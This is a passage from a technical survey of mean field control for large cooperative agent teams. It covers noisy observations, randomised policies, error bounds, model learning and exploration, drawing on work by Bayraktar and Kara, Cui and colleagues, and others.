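where νₜᴺ is the distribution of the agents' actions and wₜ is random noise. Each agent i receives its own noisy reading of the hidden state, yₜⁱ. The readings have the same accuracy for all agents, but their errors are independent. An agent can use all its own past readings and actions, but it sees nothing from the other agents. The team minimises its expected total cost over a fixed number of steps, and the cost at each step depends on the hidden state and the distribution of actions.

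The coin example is a one-step case of this model. The coin is the hidden state, an agent's local state is its reading, and the cost is the share of agents that name the wrong side.

In the infinite population, the distribution of actions is a deterministic function of the hidden state's path. If every agent states its own reading, exactly 60 per cent say heads when the coin shows heads, and 40 per cent say heads when it shows tails. No agent knows which case has occurred, but a designer can calculate both distributions in advance.

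The planning problem is therefore deterministic even though the hidden state is random. The designer tracks Pₜ, the joint probability distribution of all hidden states and readings so far and all past actions. Given the rule γₜ that agents use to choose their next actions, the next distribution is Pₜ₊₁ = F(Pₜ, γₜ). The designer receives no new information during the run, so it can choose every rule beforehand. Bayraktar and Kara write this as a dynamic programme:

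Vₜ(P) = min over γ of { E[cost at step t] + Vₜ₊₁(F(P, γ)) }.

### Why the agents randomise

Bayraktar and Kara state that agents in the infinite population must randomise their actions to be optimal. The two-site example already needed random choices, and noise in the agents' readings does not remove that need. Suppose the agents in the coin example choose between two actions, and the cost is again the distance between one half and the share choosing the first. The best deterministic rule is for each agent to choose according to its reading, which gives a 60 to 40 split one way or the other and a cost of 0.1. If each agent instead chooses by tossing its own fair coin, the cost is zero.

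The designer could get the same result by telling half the population always to take the first action and the other half always to take the second. Bayraktar and Kara prove that a single randomised policy can replace any such mixture of policies and produce the same distribution of actions for every path of the hidden state. Agents may need to remember their own actions to follow it. Here, each agent would toss a coin to choose an action at the first step and then repeat that action at every later step.

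This result justifies giving every agent the same policy in the limit, even though different policies may be better in a finite team. The proof starts with a near-optimal policy for each of the N agents and assigns each policy to a fraction 1/N of an infinite population. It then replaces this mixture with a single policy. The costs in the finite team and the infinite population differ by order 1/√N, so the best shared policy for the limit is near-optimal for the team.

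### What the guarantee covers

Suppose all N agents follow an optimal policy for the infinite population. According to Bayraktar and Kara's theorem, their total cost over T steps exceeds that of the best decentralised team by at most

2(M₀ + M₁ + … + M_{T−1})/√N.

The benchmark includes teams whose members follow different policies, but each agent must still rely on its own readings and actions. The theorem assumes that the dynamics, costs and observation probabilities are Lipschitz and that each action is a single number in a bounded range. The rate is slower for actions with more dimensions.

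The constants Mₜ grow exponentially with the length of the memory that the policy uses. Let K_f be the Lipschitz constant of the hidden state's dynamics, and let K_O measure how strongly the probabilities of different readings respond to the hidden state. If K_f is below 1, the growth factor per step is

1 + K_O K_f/(1 − K_f).

For K_f = 0.5 and K_O = 1, this factor is 2. In long runs, each extra step roughly doubles the bound, so keeping the same guarantee requires about four times as many agents. Ten extra steps require about a million times as many. If K_O is 0.1, the factor is 1.1, and ten extra steps require about seven times as many agents.

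Errors grow this way because agents remember past readings. Random variation in the team's actions slightly changes the hidden state, which changes the readings. Every later action may depend on those readings, so an old error can keep affecting the team even if its direct effect on the hidden state fades.

The formula for Mₜ describes this growth better than it describes the actual size of the error. It gives M₀ = 0, which would mean no loss in a one-step problem, but agents who toss coins to split evenly already have an error of order 1/√N at the first step.

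A team can also have a small loss relative to this benchmark and still perform poorly. Less informative readings reduce K_O and improve the bound, because agents' actions respond less to small changes in the hidden state, but such readings also make the best decentralised team worse. In the original coin example, if readings were right only half the time, no decentralised policy could earn more than 0.5. Guessing would then be optimal by this standard, even though an agent that saw the coin would earn 1.

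Finding the optimal policy remains an open computational problem. The infinite-population formulation replaces a search over N agents' policies with a search over one, but Bayraktar and Kara acknowledge that their dynamic programme is not directly tractable. Even with two possible readings and two actions, an agent can have about 700,000 histories of readings and actions over ten steps, and a general policy needs an action probability for each. Bayraktar and Kara suggest searching within a limited family of policies, or using only part of an agent's history, but leave both approaches to future work.

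## Agents with noisy or partial observations

Most of the local policies described so far take the agent's exact local state as input. In practice, a robot estimates its position from noisy measurements, and a drone in a flock may see only how nearby drones are turning relative to itself. Such agents do not know the population distribution, and they are also uncertain of their own state.

If sensor errors are independent across agents, they average out in a large population, like other individual noise. The distribution of agents across states therefore remains predictable even when no agent knows its own state exactly. But an agent can do less with this prediction when it is unsure of its own state.

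### Misreading one's own site

An invented example shows how much this can reduce a team's reward. Each agent is at site A or site B, and at each step it can stay or switch. The team's reward is the share of agents at A. Half the agents start at each site. Before acting, each agent gets a reading of its own site that is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the other agents and of earlier readings. Agents have no memory.

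The natural rule is to stay after reading A and switch after reading B. If a share m of the population is at A, a share 0.8m reads its site correctly and stays there. Another 0.8(1 − m) of the population is at B, reads its site correctly and moves to A. Exactly 80 per cent of the population therefore ends up at A, whatever m was.

No other memoryless rule does better. Suppose agents switch with probability p after reading A and with probability q after reading B. The next share at A is then

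m′ = m + p(0.2 − m) + q(0.8 − m).

When m is between 0.2 and 0.8, the best choice is p = 0 and q = 1, which gives 0.8. The worst choice gives 0.2, so a team that starts evenly split always stays in this range, even if its rule changes from step to step. Giving agents different rules does not help either, because each agent's probability of being at A follows the same formula.

Agents that read their site correctly would all be at A after one step, while agents with noisy observations average 80 per cent. This gap of 20 percentage points persists from then on, for every team size. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted loss after the start is 1.8 out of a possible 9. A larger team only reduces the variation around 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for 100 agents and 0.4 for 10,000.

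Broadcasting the population distribution would hardly help. Once 80 per cent of the agents are at A, 16 per cent of the population is at A but misreads it as B, and another 16 per cent is at B and reads it correctly, so an agent that reads B is equally likely to be at either site. A team that sees its distribution can gain only by staying put when more than 80 per cent happen to land at A, and this gain vanishes as the team grows.

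### Adding observations to the model

In 2023 Cui and colleagues proposed a general model for such teams. At each step, agent i receives an observation yⁱ drawn from P^y(y | x, μᴺ), which may depend on its own state x and the team's distribution μᴺ. It then draws an action from πₜ(u | y) and moves to its next state by the same transition rule as before. The observation may be a noisy position, the average heading of the agents within sensor range, or nothing. The team's reward is a function of its distribution, and the average of individual rewards is a special case.

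All agents share one memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation and the time step. Cui and colleagues chose this restriction for simple machines, such as small robots or nanoparticles that can do little computing.

Controlling a team of this kind is a Dec-POMDP, which is intractable in general. Cui and colleagues simplify the problem in three steps.

### From many agents to one planner

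The first step replaces the team with an infinite population. The update equation gains one stage, because an observation now comes between the state and the action:

μₜ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ Σ_y Σᵤ μₜ(x) P^y(y | x, μₜ) πₜ(u | y) P(x′ | x, u, μₜ)

Theorem 1 justifies this replacement. At any fixed time, the team's actual distribution converges to μₜ as N grows, uniformly over all policies in the class. With finitely many states and actions, the error is of order 1/√N.

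The proof tracks sampling errors from step to step, as it does for agents that see their own states. But if observations depend on the population, an error in the distribution also changes what the agents see, and therefore what they do. This feedback lets agents respond to the actual population, which they could not do with only a fixed schedule and their own states, but it can also magnify errors.

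The theorem requires the transition rule, the observation probabilities and the reward to be Lipschitz, and all policies in the class to share one Lipschitz constant. Any policy meets the last condition automatically if there are finitely many possible observations. The theorem also excludes common noise.

Corollary 1 uses the convergence to show that a policy that is optimal for the infinite population is near-optimal for a large enough team, compared with the other policies in the class. The proof picks a time after which discounted rewards contribute little and applies Theorem 1 to the steps before it. The corollary therefore holds for any discount factor below 1, whereas Mondal and colleagues need γS_P < 1, but it gives no rate of convergence.

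The second step lets the policy take the distribution μₜ as an extra input. Under Corollary 2, this input does not improve the best achievable result when the population is infinite and its starting distribution is known. Inserting the computed distributions into the best policy of this kind gives an equally good policy that needs only observations. Mondal and colleagues make the same substitution for agents that know their own states.

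The extra input still helps the planner because it makes the third step possible. In that step, Cui and colleagues rewrite the problem as an MDP over distributions, like the one for agents that see their own states, except that the planner's rule assigns action probabilities to observations instead of local states.

The planner knows exactly how many agents are in each state, but it cannot give different orders to agents whose observations are the same. In the misread-site example, it knows that 20 per cent of the agents are at B but cannot give orders to them alone.

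This restriction can simplify the planner's choice. With ten states, two observations and two actions, a rule consists of two probabilities, compared with ten if agents saw their states. The planner must still track the distribution over all ten states. Cui and colleagues conclude that partial observation adds surprisingly little complexity to ordinary mean field control. The problem is still not easy, since distributions and rules vary continuously and a planner usually has to approximate the solution.

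By Theorem 2, the planner has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed rule to each distribution if there are finitely many actions and the set of observations meets a mild geometric condition. Starting from the initial distribution μ₀, a designer can use this policy to list the rule for each step in advance. By Corollary 3, this list is near-optimal for a large team.

### Shared and private coin tosses

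Corollary 3 applies only if the planner's policy is deterministic. Cui and colleagues explain why with the example of a team that should gather at either of two sites, A or B. A planner could toss a coin and send everyone to the same site. Without a shared coin, each agent tosses its own, and about half go to each site.

Suppose the reward is the probability that two randomly chosen agents are at the same site. If the planner tosses one coin for the whole team, the reward is always 1. If each agent tosses its own coin, the reward is about 1/2 for a large team. The rule "go to A" also earns 1 and needs no coin. In general, the better of two rules does at least as well as a shared coin toss between them, because the coin toss gives the average of their values.

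The rule itself may still require each agent to randomise. If the team should spread evenly over the two sites, the planner should always choose the same rule, under which each agent tosses its own coin to pick a site.

### Near-optimal for agents that see equally little

Corollaries 1 and 3 compare a policy only with other shared, memoryless policies that use the same observations. In the misread-site example, switching after reading B is optimal among these policies but still leaves a fifth of the team at the wrong site.

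A designer can estimate how much value a team loses to poor observations by solving the infinite-population problem twice, once with the real sensors and once as if agents saw their own states. For large teams, the difference between the two values is close to the actual loss. In the example the difference is 1.8, and increasing N will not reduce it.

The benchmark of Cui and colleagues also excludes teams whose members follow different policies. An earlier result suggests that large teams lose little by sharing one policy. *Optimality of Independently Randomized Symmetric Policies for Exchangeable Stochastic Teams* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2020) studies agents with private noisy observations, which may include information about the agent's past. The agents affect one another only through the team's average state and average action. Noise is independent across agents, but a shared random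 quantity may influence the costs and the initial states. If the dynamics and costs are continuous and the action set is compact, then in an infinite team some shared policy, with each agent randomising privately, does at least as well as any assignment of different policies based on the same kind of observations. The loss from using this shared policy in a finite team goes to zero as N grows.

The proof had to compare policies for the whole team, because no single agent in an infinite team affects the average cost. Even a very bad policy would therefore pass a test that only checks whether any agent can improve the outcome alone.

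### Experiments with flocks and swarms

In 2023, Cui and colleagues tested their approach on three tasks, usually with 200 agents and three random seeds. They trained the planner on a simulated team using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

In the aggregation task, agents in a square with sides of length 2 should gather at one point. Each agent sees its own position with an error whose standard deviation is 0.2 in each direction. It can move at most 0.1 per step, and random disturbances to its movement also have a standard deviation of 0.2. Agents therefore cannot stay exactly together, but the learned policy brought them to the middle.

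The second task uses the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking. Agents move forward at constant speed and control only how sharply they turn. Each agent observes the average heading of the agents within a distance of 0.25, relative to its own heading. It does not observe its position or absolute direction. The goal is for all agents to face the same way. Cui and colleagues ran this task on several surfaces, including a torus, where an agent that leaves one side of the square re-enters on the opposite side, and a Möbius strip, where crossing an edge flips the agent's direction. On surfaces with edges that flip direction, the agents learned to avoid headings that would take them across those edges.

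The measure of alignment is the length of the average heading vector, which is 0 if the headings cancel out and 1 if they are identical. It exceeded 0.9 on every surface and came close to 0.99 on the torus. For normally distributed headings, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to standard deviations of about 26 and 8 degrees.

The third task, based on the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators, is the same except that agents do not move. Training was less stable and the final alignment was worse. Cui and colleagues suggest that movement makes alignment easier over time. In the Kuramoto task each agent always has the same neighbours, so agreement has to spread through a fixed network.

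These tasks depart from the theory's assumptions in two ways. The sensor has a sharp cutoff, so an agent's observation can jump when a neighbour moves slightly into or out of range. This violates the Lipschitz condition, which a sensor that faded with distance would satisfy. Each agent also sees far fewer than 200 others. If 200 agents are spread evenly over the square, only about ten are within range, so observations are much noisier than the team's size would suggest. The approximation requires many agents within each sensor's range as well as in the whole team.

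Cui and colleagues also transferred the trained policies to teams of other sizes. Performance quickly approached its limit as the number of agents grew, as Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 predict.

Another test on the torus compared agents whose rule depended on the observed distribution with agents that followed a list of rules fixed in advance. There was little difference between them. But this is a mild test of computing the distribution, because agents that used the first rule on the list at every step also aligned, even from starting distributions that had not occurred in training. A tightly packed team did lose some of its alignment before regaining it. In this task a good rule hardly depends on how the population is distributed, so an error in the computed distribution would do little harm.

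The distribution was more useful in training. When Cui and colleagues hid it from the planner, PPO learned no useful behaviour, even though a single fixed rule would have been enough.

### What equal performance implies

Cui and colleagues compared their mean field method with two widely used algorithms. In independent PPO, each agent learns from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment. Multi-agent PPO adds an estimate of future rewards that can use global information during training. With 200 agents, the mean field method usually achieved about the same reward as these two.

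This result is expected from the theory if all three methods work well. Identical agents usually train one shared network. If that network has no memory, the baselines search the same class of shared, memoryless policies as the mean field method, so the best policy available to each method is equally good. Mean field control may therefore explain why ordinary methods can find good policies for large teams, even if it does not improve on those policies.

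Equal returns do not show that any of the methods came close to the optimum, since all three could fall short by a similar amount. The best possible return on these tasks is unknown. Cui and colleagues also gave the algorithms the same settings, which may not suit them equally well. With three seeds, only large differences can be detected.

The mean field method did need less computing time. For 50 agents in the two-dimensional aggregation task, one training step took 5.6 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for independent PPO. The planner makes one choice for the whole team at each time step, whereas independent PPO has to process every agent's data. These times do not measure how long each method takes to reach a given return, but they suggest that using a single planner is useful even when it does not lead to better policies.

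### Adding memory

In the misread-site example, the permanent loss is due entirely to the memoryless restriction. An agent that remembers its readings and moves can infer with growing confidence where it started, and therefore where it is now. If it always goes to the site it judges most likely to be A, it is at A with probability 0.8 after one reading, 0.90 after three, 0.94 after five and 0.99 after eleven. The share of the team at A therefore approaches 100 per cent with the same sensors.

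Much of this gain requires very little memory. Suppose each agent has one bit, which records whether its previous reading was B. The agent switches only after two readings of B in a row, then clears the bit. An agent at A leaves by mistake once every 30 steps on average, while an agent at B takes about 2.8 steps to leave. In the long run, about 91 per cent of the team is at A. If the team starts evenly split, the share at A passes 90 per cent after five steps.

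Cui and colleagues show how to include such memory by adding its contents to the agent's state and making writes to memory part of the agent's action. The policy is still memoryless in this larger model, so the same theorems apply. The benchmark class now contains all shared policies with that much memory.

However, each bit of memory doubles the number of states. For N agents and S states, the proof of Theorem 1 bounds the sampling error of one step by 2S/√N. The bound is 4/√N for two sites without memory, 8/√N with one bit, and 4,096/√N with ten bits, which falls below 1 only for teams of more than about 17 million agents. This bound is pessimistic for the example, where agents do not affect one another's movements and memory causes no approximation error in the expected reward. A large memory may be a problem for teams that interact strongly.

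Cui and colleagues also extend the model to policies that use an agent's entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Bayraktar and Kara's error bound for agents that share a hidden state also grows exponentially with time.

The recurrent policies of Wibault and colleagues avoid this growth by remembering only public signals. Wibault and colleagues assume that an agent knows its own current state exactly, so their policies do not address the misread-site problem, in which the useful history is private. Carmona and Laurière argue more generally that population limits, information structures and learning procedures have to be designed together. Adding memory, for example, improves what agents know but makes both the approximation and the learning problem harder.

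Private memory can also help agents correct a wrong belief about the population. *Initial Error Tolerant Distributed Mean Field Control under Partial and Discrete Information* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a mean field game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Each agent starts with its own mistaken estimate of the population's average state and then observes only samples of its own path. The average affects how every agent moves, so an agent whose path keeps deviating from its prediction has evidence that its estimate was wrong. At set times, the agent calculates which values of its own initial error and the average initial error of all agents would make its recorded path most likely. It then updates its policy and its estimate of the population.

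Jin and colleagues conclude that the estimated errors become exact as agents sample a fixed period more and more often. This cannot hold in general, because random shocks partly hide the population's effect however often an agent samples. Suppose the population pushes an agent at an unknown constant rate, and the agent's shocks have unit variance per unit of time. After T units of time, the best unbiased estimate of that rate has a standard deviation of 1/√T, regardless of how many samples the agent has taken. To reduce it to 0.1, the agent has to observe its own path for 100 units of time.

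## What the agents must agree on and learn beforehand

Even an agent with perfect sensors computes the wrong population distribution if its teammates follow a different policy from the one it assumes, or if its model of the dynamics is wrong. The team therefore has to agree on a policy and learn an accurate model before it starts. Agreeing on a policy is easy, but learning the model is harder because the main learning methods use information that the agents will not have once they are running.

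### Two optimal policies

In their paper on learning with linear approximations, Bayraktar and Kara give an example of a team that fails because its members have not agreed on a policy. An infinite population starts evenly split between states 0 and 1, and each agent's action determines its next state. The cost of a step is zero if the population is evenly split or if everyone is in state 0. When the share in state 0 is between one half and 1, the cost is the distance from that share to the nearer of the two values, so it peaks at 1/4 when three quarters of the agents are in state 0.

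One optimal policy is for every agent to toss a coin at each step. Another is for every agent to go to state 0. If each agent picks one of these policies at random, half the population goes to state 0 and the other half splits evenly between the two states. This puts three quarters of the agents in state 0 at every step, which is the worst distribution between the two optima.

The total discounted cost is γ/4 + γ²/4 + γ³/4 and so on, or

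γ/(4(1 − γ)),

which is 2.25 for γ = 0.9. The paper prints the total as γ/(1 − 4γ) (with β for the discount factor). This appears to be a slip, since that expression is negative for every γ above 1/4.

Each agent in the split population computes the wrong distribution. The coin-tossers compute an even split, and the others compute that everyone is in state 0. Observing the true distribution would not help them agree on a policy, because both policies are optimal whatever the distribution is. Adding agents does not help either, since the average cost per step is about 0.22 for a team of 100 and rises towards 0.25 as the team grows.

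To remedy this, Bayraktar and Kara propose that the agents agree on one policy before the run. A designer can arrange this by installing the same trained policy on every agent. If the optimal policy is unique, the agents do not need to agree beforehand, because they will reach the same policy by solving the same problem separately.

Even when only one policy is optimal, agents that learn their own models may fail to coordinate. Suppose that gathering in state 0 costs 0.001 per step instead of nothing, so that tossing coins is the only optimal policy. An agent that slightly underestimates this cost may still prefer to gather. The team loses 0.001 per step if all agents make this mistake, but about 0.25 if only half of them do. Agents that learn separately can easily differ in this way. In Bayraktar and Kara's method, agents that explored differently can arrive at different models even with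 unlimited data if the true model does not have exactly the form they are fitting. The method's performance guarantees therefore assume that the team agrees on one estimated model and one policy after the learning period.

### How a wrong model distorts the computed distribution

Agents that agree on a model can still agree on a wrong one. Let λ be the largest error in its transition probabilities, measured as the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong states. After one step, the computed distribution can be wrong by λ. At the next step, the old error can grow by a factor of up to K, the constant from Bayraktar and Kara's discount condition, and the model adds another error of up to λ. After t steps, the distance between the true and computed distributions of an infinite population is at most

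λ(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵗ⁻¹).

For λ = 0.01, the bound after ten steps is about 0.07 if K = 0.9 and 0.43 if K = 1.3. With K = 0.9 it never exceeds 0.1, however many steps are taken. With K = 1.3 it passes 1 after 14 steps and is then uninformative, because the distance between two distributions is never more than 1.

Sampling errors accumulate in the same way. For a team of N agents, Bayraktar and Kara replace λ in this sum with λ + 2M_N, where M_N is the sampling error of one round of draws. With two local states, M_N is about 0.4/√N, so a model error of 0.01 adds as much to the bound as sampling error in a team of 6,400 agents. In larger teams, the model is the main source of error, and adding agents does little to improve the guarantee.

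The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the taxis all stay put, and their drivers believe a taxi in a quiet zone has a 21 per cent chance of being in a busy one at the next step, when the true chance is 20 per cent. If the fleet starts evenly split, the computed share of taxis in busy zones is too high by 0.5 percentage points after one step and 0.7 after two, and the error settles at about 0.8. The bound for this model, where K is 1.3, is 43 points after ten steps.

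In an unstable population, the same small error can grow into a large one. In the invented two-state population, any imbalance grows by half at each step. If an agent's true chance of moving to state 1 is 0.01 higher than the agents believe, they compute an even split and make no correction. The true share in state 1 exceeds one half by 1 percentage point after one step, 2.5 after two and 4.8 after three, and by the ninth step everyone is in state 1. Unlike random variation, a model error can start this drift even in an infinite population.

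### Why a smaller bound does not favour computing

Bayraktar and Kara bound the cost of a wrong model both for agents that compute the distribution and for agents that observe it. Their bounds assume that the model's errors in both transition probabilities and costs are at most λ. For an infinite population whose agents compute the distribution, Theorem 11 bounds the loss by

2λ(γB − γK + 1)/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

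where B is, as before, the largest cost of one step plus the Lipschitz constant of the cost. Theorem 10, for agents that observe the distribution, has the same expression divided by a further 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the bound for observing agents is therefore ten times as large. The theorems for finite teams contain the same two terms, along with the sampling error.

These are only upper bounds, and the extra factor for observing agents comes from the method of proof, so they do not show that agents with a poor model do better if they ignore the real population. For computing agents, Bayraktar and Kara follow the true and computed distributions forward in time and add up the differences in cost. For observing agents, they compare the value of the policy under the true and estimated models. The estimated model may be discontinuous, so they cannot assume that its values change smoothly with the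 distribution. They therefore go through the values of the true model, which adds an error at every step. If the estimated model meets the same Lipschitz conditions as the true one, a direct comparison gives observing agents the same bound as computing agents.

The unstable population shows how misleading the comparison can be. Let each agent's action shift its chance of moving to state 1 by up to 0.2 in either direction, and let γ = 0.5, which satisfies the condition γK < 1. The bound for agents that observe the distribution is twice the bound for agents that compute it, but the observing agents have the lower total cost. They see the imbalance and correct it using the wrong model, which leaves an imbalance of 1 percentage point at each step and a total cost of 0.010. The computing agents let the imbalance grow, and their total cost is 0.036. With γ = 0.9, where the theorems no longer apply,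 the total cost is 0.09 for observing agents and 2.6 for computing agents.

Neither bound is informative for the taxi model. With a model error of 0.01, the bounds are about 12 for computing drivers and 41 for observing drivers, while a taxi's total cost cannot exceed about 39.

### What the training methods require

A designer can avoid some of these problems by training one policy centrally and giving it to every agent. Mondal and colleagues' algorithm uses a natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures step size by the change in the policy's action probabilities rather than in its parameters.

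The algorithm simulates one representative agent together with the distribution of the infinite population. It stops at a random time and records the agent's state, the distribution and the agent's action. It then continues to a second random time, adding up rewards, to estimate how much better or worse that action is than the policy's average. It uses many such samples to work out which direction to change the policy in.

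The designer must know the whole transition rule to move the distribution forward in each simulation, and the reward function to score the actions. The method therefore suits a designer who has a model and needs a good policy for it. It does not give agents in an unknown environment a way to learn the model.

Mondal and colleagues show that the algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻³ samples to reach an accuracy of ε, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. When a team of N agents runs the local versions of the trained policies, the loss is guaranteed to be at most on the order of the larger of the training error ε and the approximation error (√S + √A)/√N, plus a term for how well the chosen family of policies can represent good ones. Making the team 100 times as large cuts the approximation error to a tenth, and cutting the training error by the same factor takes about 1,000 times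 as many samples.

The guarantee applies to the average value of all the policies produced during training. At least one of these policies is at least as good as the average, but it may not be the last. The guarantee also requires every change in the policy's parameters to have some minimum effect on its behaviour. A neural network with redundant parameters does not meet this condition.

For agents with partial observations, Cui and colleagues train directly on a finite team using the PPO algorithm, without needing a model. At each time step, a central policy takes the team's actual distribution as input and draws one decision rule at random, which all agents apply to their own observations. If the team's reward is higher than expected, the algorithm makes similar rules more likely.

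All agents have to use the same draw. If each drew its own rule, the team would follow a mixture of rules, like the split population in Bayraktar and Kara's example, and the reward would measure the mixture instead of any one rule.

Cui and colleagues prove that the policy gradient measured on a team of N agents approaches the true gradient for the infinite population as N grows, so training on a large team changes the policy in nearly the right direction. Training can still end at a local optimum, and the theorem does not give the number of samples needed. Convergence proofs for gradient methods in finite MDPs do not cover this method, because an MDP over distributions is not finite. The experiments also use PPO instead of the plain gradient.

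For problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Carmona and Laurière cover training with a simulator of an infinite population and with a simulator of a finite one. A finite team is usually easier to obtain, but it gives noisier information about the infinite-population problem.

### Why agents should explore together

Bayraktar and Kara's agents estimate the model themselves. The agents assume that each transition probability is approximately a weighted sum of known functions of the distribution, such as 1, m and m², where m is the share of agents that are busy. After each step, an agent compares its predictions with the cost and next state it observed, and adjusts the weights in proportion to the errors.

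To learn how the distribution affects its transitions, the agent has to experience different distributions, which is difficult in a large team. Suppose each taxi in an infinite fleet explores by tossing its own coin to decide whether to relocate. If the current busy share is m, the next is 0.5 − 0.35m. From an even split, the share goes to 32.5 per cent, 38.6, 36.5 and 37.2, and settles at 37.0. Individual taxis continue to move at random after that, but the agent experiences no new distributions.

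At that busy share, a taxi that stays in a busy zone has a 46 per cent chance of being in a quiet one at the next step. A driver can estimate this chance very accurately but cannot tell whether it depends on the busy share, because a model in which it is always 46 per cent fits the data perfectly. If a new policy raised the busy share to 60 per cent, the true chance would be 62 per cent, and the fleet would perform worse than the driver's model predicted.

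Giving the agents different exploration policies does not solve this. Bayraktar and Kara show that an infinite population follows a deterministic path as long as the agents randomise independently. The population follows a mixture of their policies and can still settle at one distribution.

They therefore let the agents share a random signal, which selects one exploration rule for the whole team at each step. In the taxi model, one rule might be for taxis in busy zones to relocate and those in quiet zones to stay. Every taxi then has a 20 per cent chance of being in a busy zone at the next step, so the busy share becomes 20 per cent, whatever it was before. If the next signal selects the opposite rule, the share rises to 66 per cent. A fleet that starts evenly split can visit shares anywhere between these two values by switching at random between such rules.

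Bayraktar and Kara prove that the agents' estimates converge if the signal has a positive chance of bringing the population to one particular distribution from any other. The rule that resets the share to 20 per cent also meets this condition. The estimates converge to the best fit for the distributions that occur in training, so they can be poor for others, for example if the fleet later starts with 90 per cent of its taxis in busy zones.

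The simulations of the taxi model showed the same difference. The share of busy taxis tended to get stuck in certain regions with independent randomness, while the fleet covered more of the possible distributions with a shared signal. In this comparison, Bayraktar and Kara measured which distributions the fleet visited, not how much better the resulting policies were.

In a finite team, random variation always moves the distribution a little, so the estimates can converge without a shared signal. One sufficient condition for this is that every agent always has at least probability p of moving to a particular state. All N agents then move there together with probability at least pᴺ, which resets the team. For 100 taxis and p = 0.2, this lower bound is about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the argument shows that the estimates converge eventually but not that they do so within any useful time.

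A larger team also explores less. If the taxis rarely relocate, the busy share varies a tenth as much in a fleet of 10,000 as in a fleet of 100. Estimating how transitions respond to the busy share is then like fitting a line through points that are ten times closer together, so the larger fleet needs about 100 times as much data for the same accuracy.

Narrow exploration can also magnify errors in the form of the model. Suppose that the true model is within η of some weighted sum of d known functions. Bayraktar and Kara prove that the learned model is then within

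η(1 + 2√(d/v))

of the true one at every distribution, where v measures how much those functions vary during training. (It is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of their average products.) For the functions 1 and m, the factor in brackets is about 12 if training covers all busy shares equally. It is about 70 for the fleet of 100 taxis and 680 for the fleet of 10,000. If the busy share never changes, v is zero and there is no bound at all. The size that makes a team predictable when it runs a policy also makes it a poor source of data for learning one.

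*Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games* applies a similar idea to self-interested agents. This 2021 paper adds common noise for exploration to a game that has none. The learners can know what this noise is, so it does not cause the problems that an unobserved rainstorm does. A team can generate the noise without communicating if the designer gives every agent the same random seed and the agents stay synchronized. Cui and colleagues suggest shared seeds for training without a central controller, but their agents would still have to observe the population distribution.

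### Learning without a global signal

Agents can run a policy on local information much more easily than they can learn one that way. In Bayraktar and Kara's method, each agent records the distribution of the whole team at every step of training. They call the method independent learning because agents do not share their states or actions. Only after training can the agents stop observing the distribution and compute it from the learned model. Training therefore requires a source for the distribution, such as a simulator or a test area with extra sensors.

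An agent's own experience contains some information about the population. If all agents in a large team follow the same rules, each agent's state is a random draw from the population distribution. Suppose the taxis explore with a shared signal that every driver knows. After each reset, a driver is in a busy zone 20 per cent of the time and can learn this by counting. The driver can also record how often a taxi that stays in a busy zone right after a reset ends up in a quiet one, which is 34 per cent of the time. By repeating this for other sequences of signals, the driver could learn how the transitions depend on the busy share.

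This would be slow. After 400 resets, the driver's estimate of the busy share would still have a standard error of 2 percentage points, whereas a broadcast would give the share at once. It would also fail if the drivers faced shared shocks that this driver could not see, or if the other drivers changed their rules in the meantime. Bayraktar and Kara's convergence proof does not cover such a learner.

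Other drivers do change their rules if they are learning too. In independent Q-learning, as in independent PPO, each agent learns from its own experience alone, so when its rewards change, it cannot tell whether its own action or its teammates' learning was responsible. Engineers have used independent Q-learning widely, for instance to control traffic signals, but according to Mondal and colleagues it too lacked a convergence guarantee in 2022.

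Changing the objective can make the learning problem smaller. Bayraktar and Kara describe work by Angiuli and colleagues in which agents use only their local states and try to minimise the cost after the population's distribution has stabilised. The learner then needs a value only for each pair of local state and action, instead of for every distribution. This approach ignores earlier costs, so it suits long runs better than short ones.

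Learning is also easier if agents do not affect one another's movements. Guo, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Strategies for Finite Population LQG Social Control*, study N agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. An agent's next state depends only on its own state, action and noise. The team's average state enters only through the costs, which penalise agents for being far from a multiple of it. The best decentralised strategy has the form

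uₖ = Kₖ(xₖ − x̄ₖ) + K̄ₖx̄ₖ,

where xₖ is the agent's state at step k and x̄ₖ is its expected value. The matrices Kₖ and K̄ₖ determine how strongly the agent responds to its own deviation and to the expected state.

Guo and colleagues find these matrices without knowing the dynamics. They first construct a procedure that uses the dynamics, alternating between evaluating a strategy and improving it, and prove that it converges to the optimum. They then develop a version that uses data instead. The designer still has to know the costs. The agents also need x̄ₖ when they run the strategy, and obtaining it requires either a model or an average over many runs.

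The method finds the best decentralised strategy for the actual number of agents rather than for an infinite team, which matters when the team is small. If the cost is the squared distance between an agent and the team's average, an agent that moves away also pulls the average towards itself. In a team of N agents, its random deviations therefore count for only 1 − 1/N of their full weight, which is half for two agents and 99 per cent for 100. A strategy designed for an infinite team gives them full weight.

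In this model, an agent's own path contains all the information about the dynamics, because the population does not influence them. This is not true of the taxi fleet, where a driver's chances depend on where the other taxis are. Agents in such a team can instead pool what they know by exchanging messages over a network, as in *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025).

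## Estimating the population by messages, samples or neighbours

Agents can estimate the population distribution without a full broadcast of it. They can exchange counts with agents in radio range, ask a random sample of teammates for their locations, or watch only the few agents that affect them. These estimates are most useful when computing the distribution fails because the dynamics are unstable, the model is wrong or the agents cannot see a shared shock.

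### Counting agents by exchanging messages

In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, Benjamin and Abate study agents that move around a grid and communicate only with nearby agents. To estimate how the team is distributed over the grid, each agent counts the agents in the cells it can see, broadcasts these counts, and fills the gaps in its own list with counts from its neighbours. After a fixed number of communication rounds, it subtracts the total of its counts from the team size, which it must know, and spreads the remainder evenly over the cells it has no count for.

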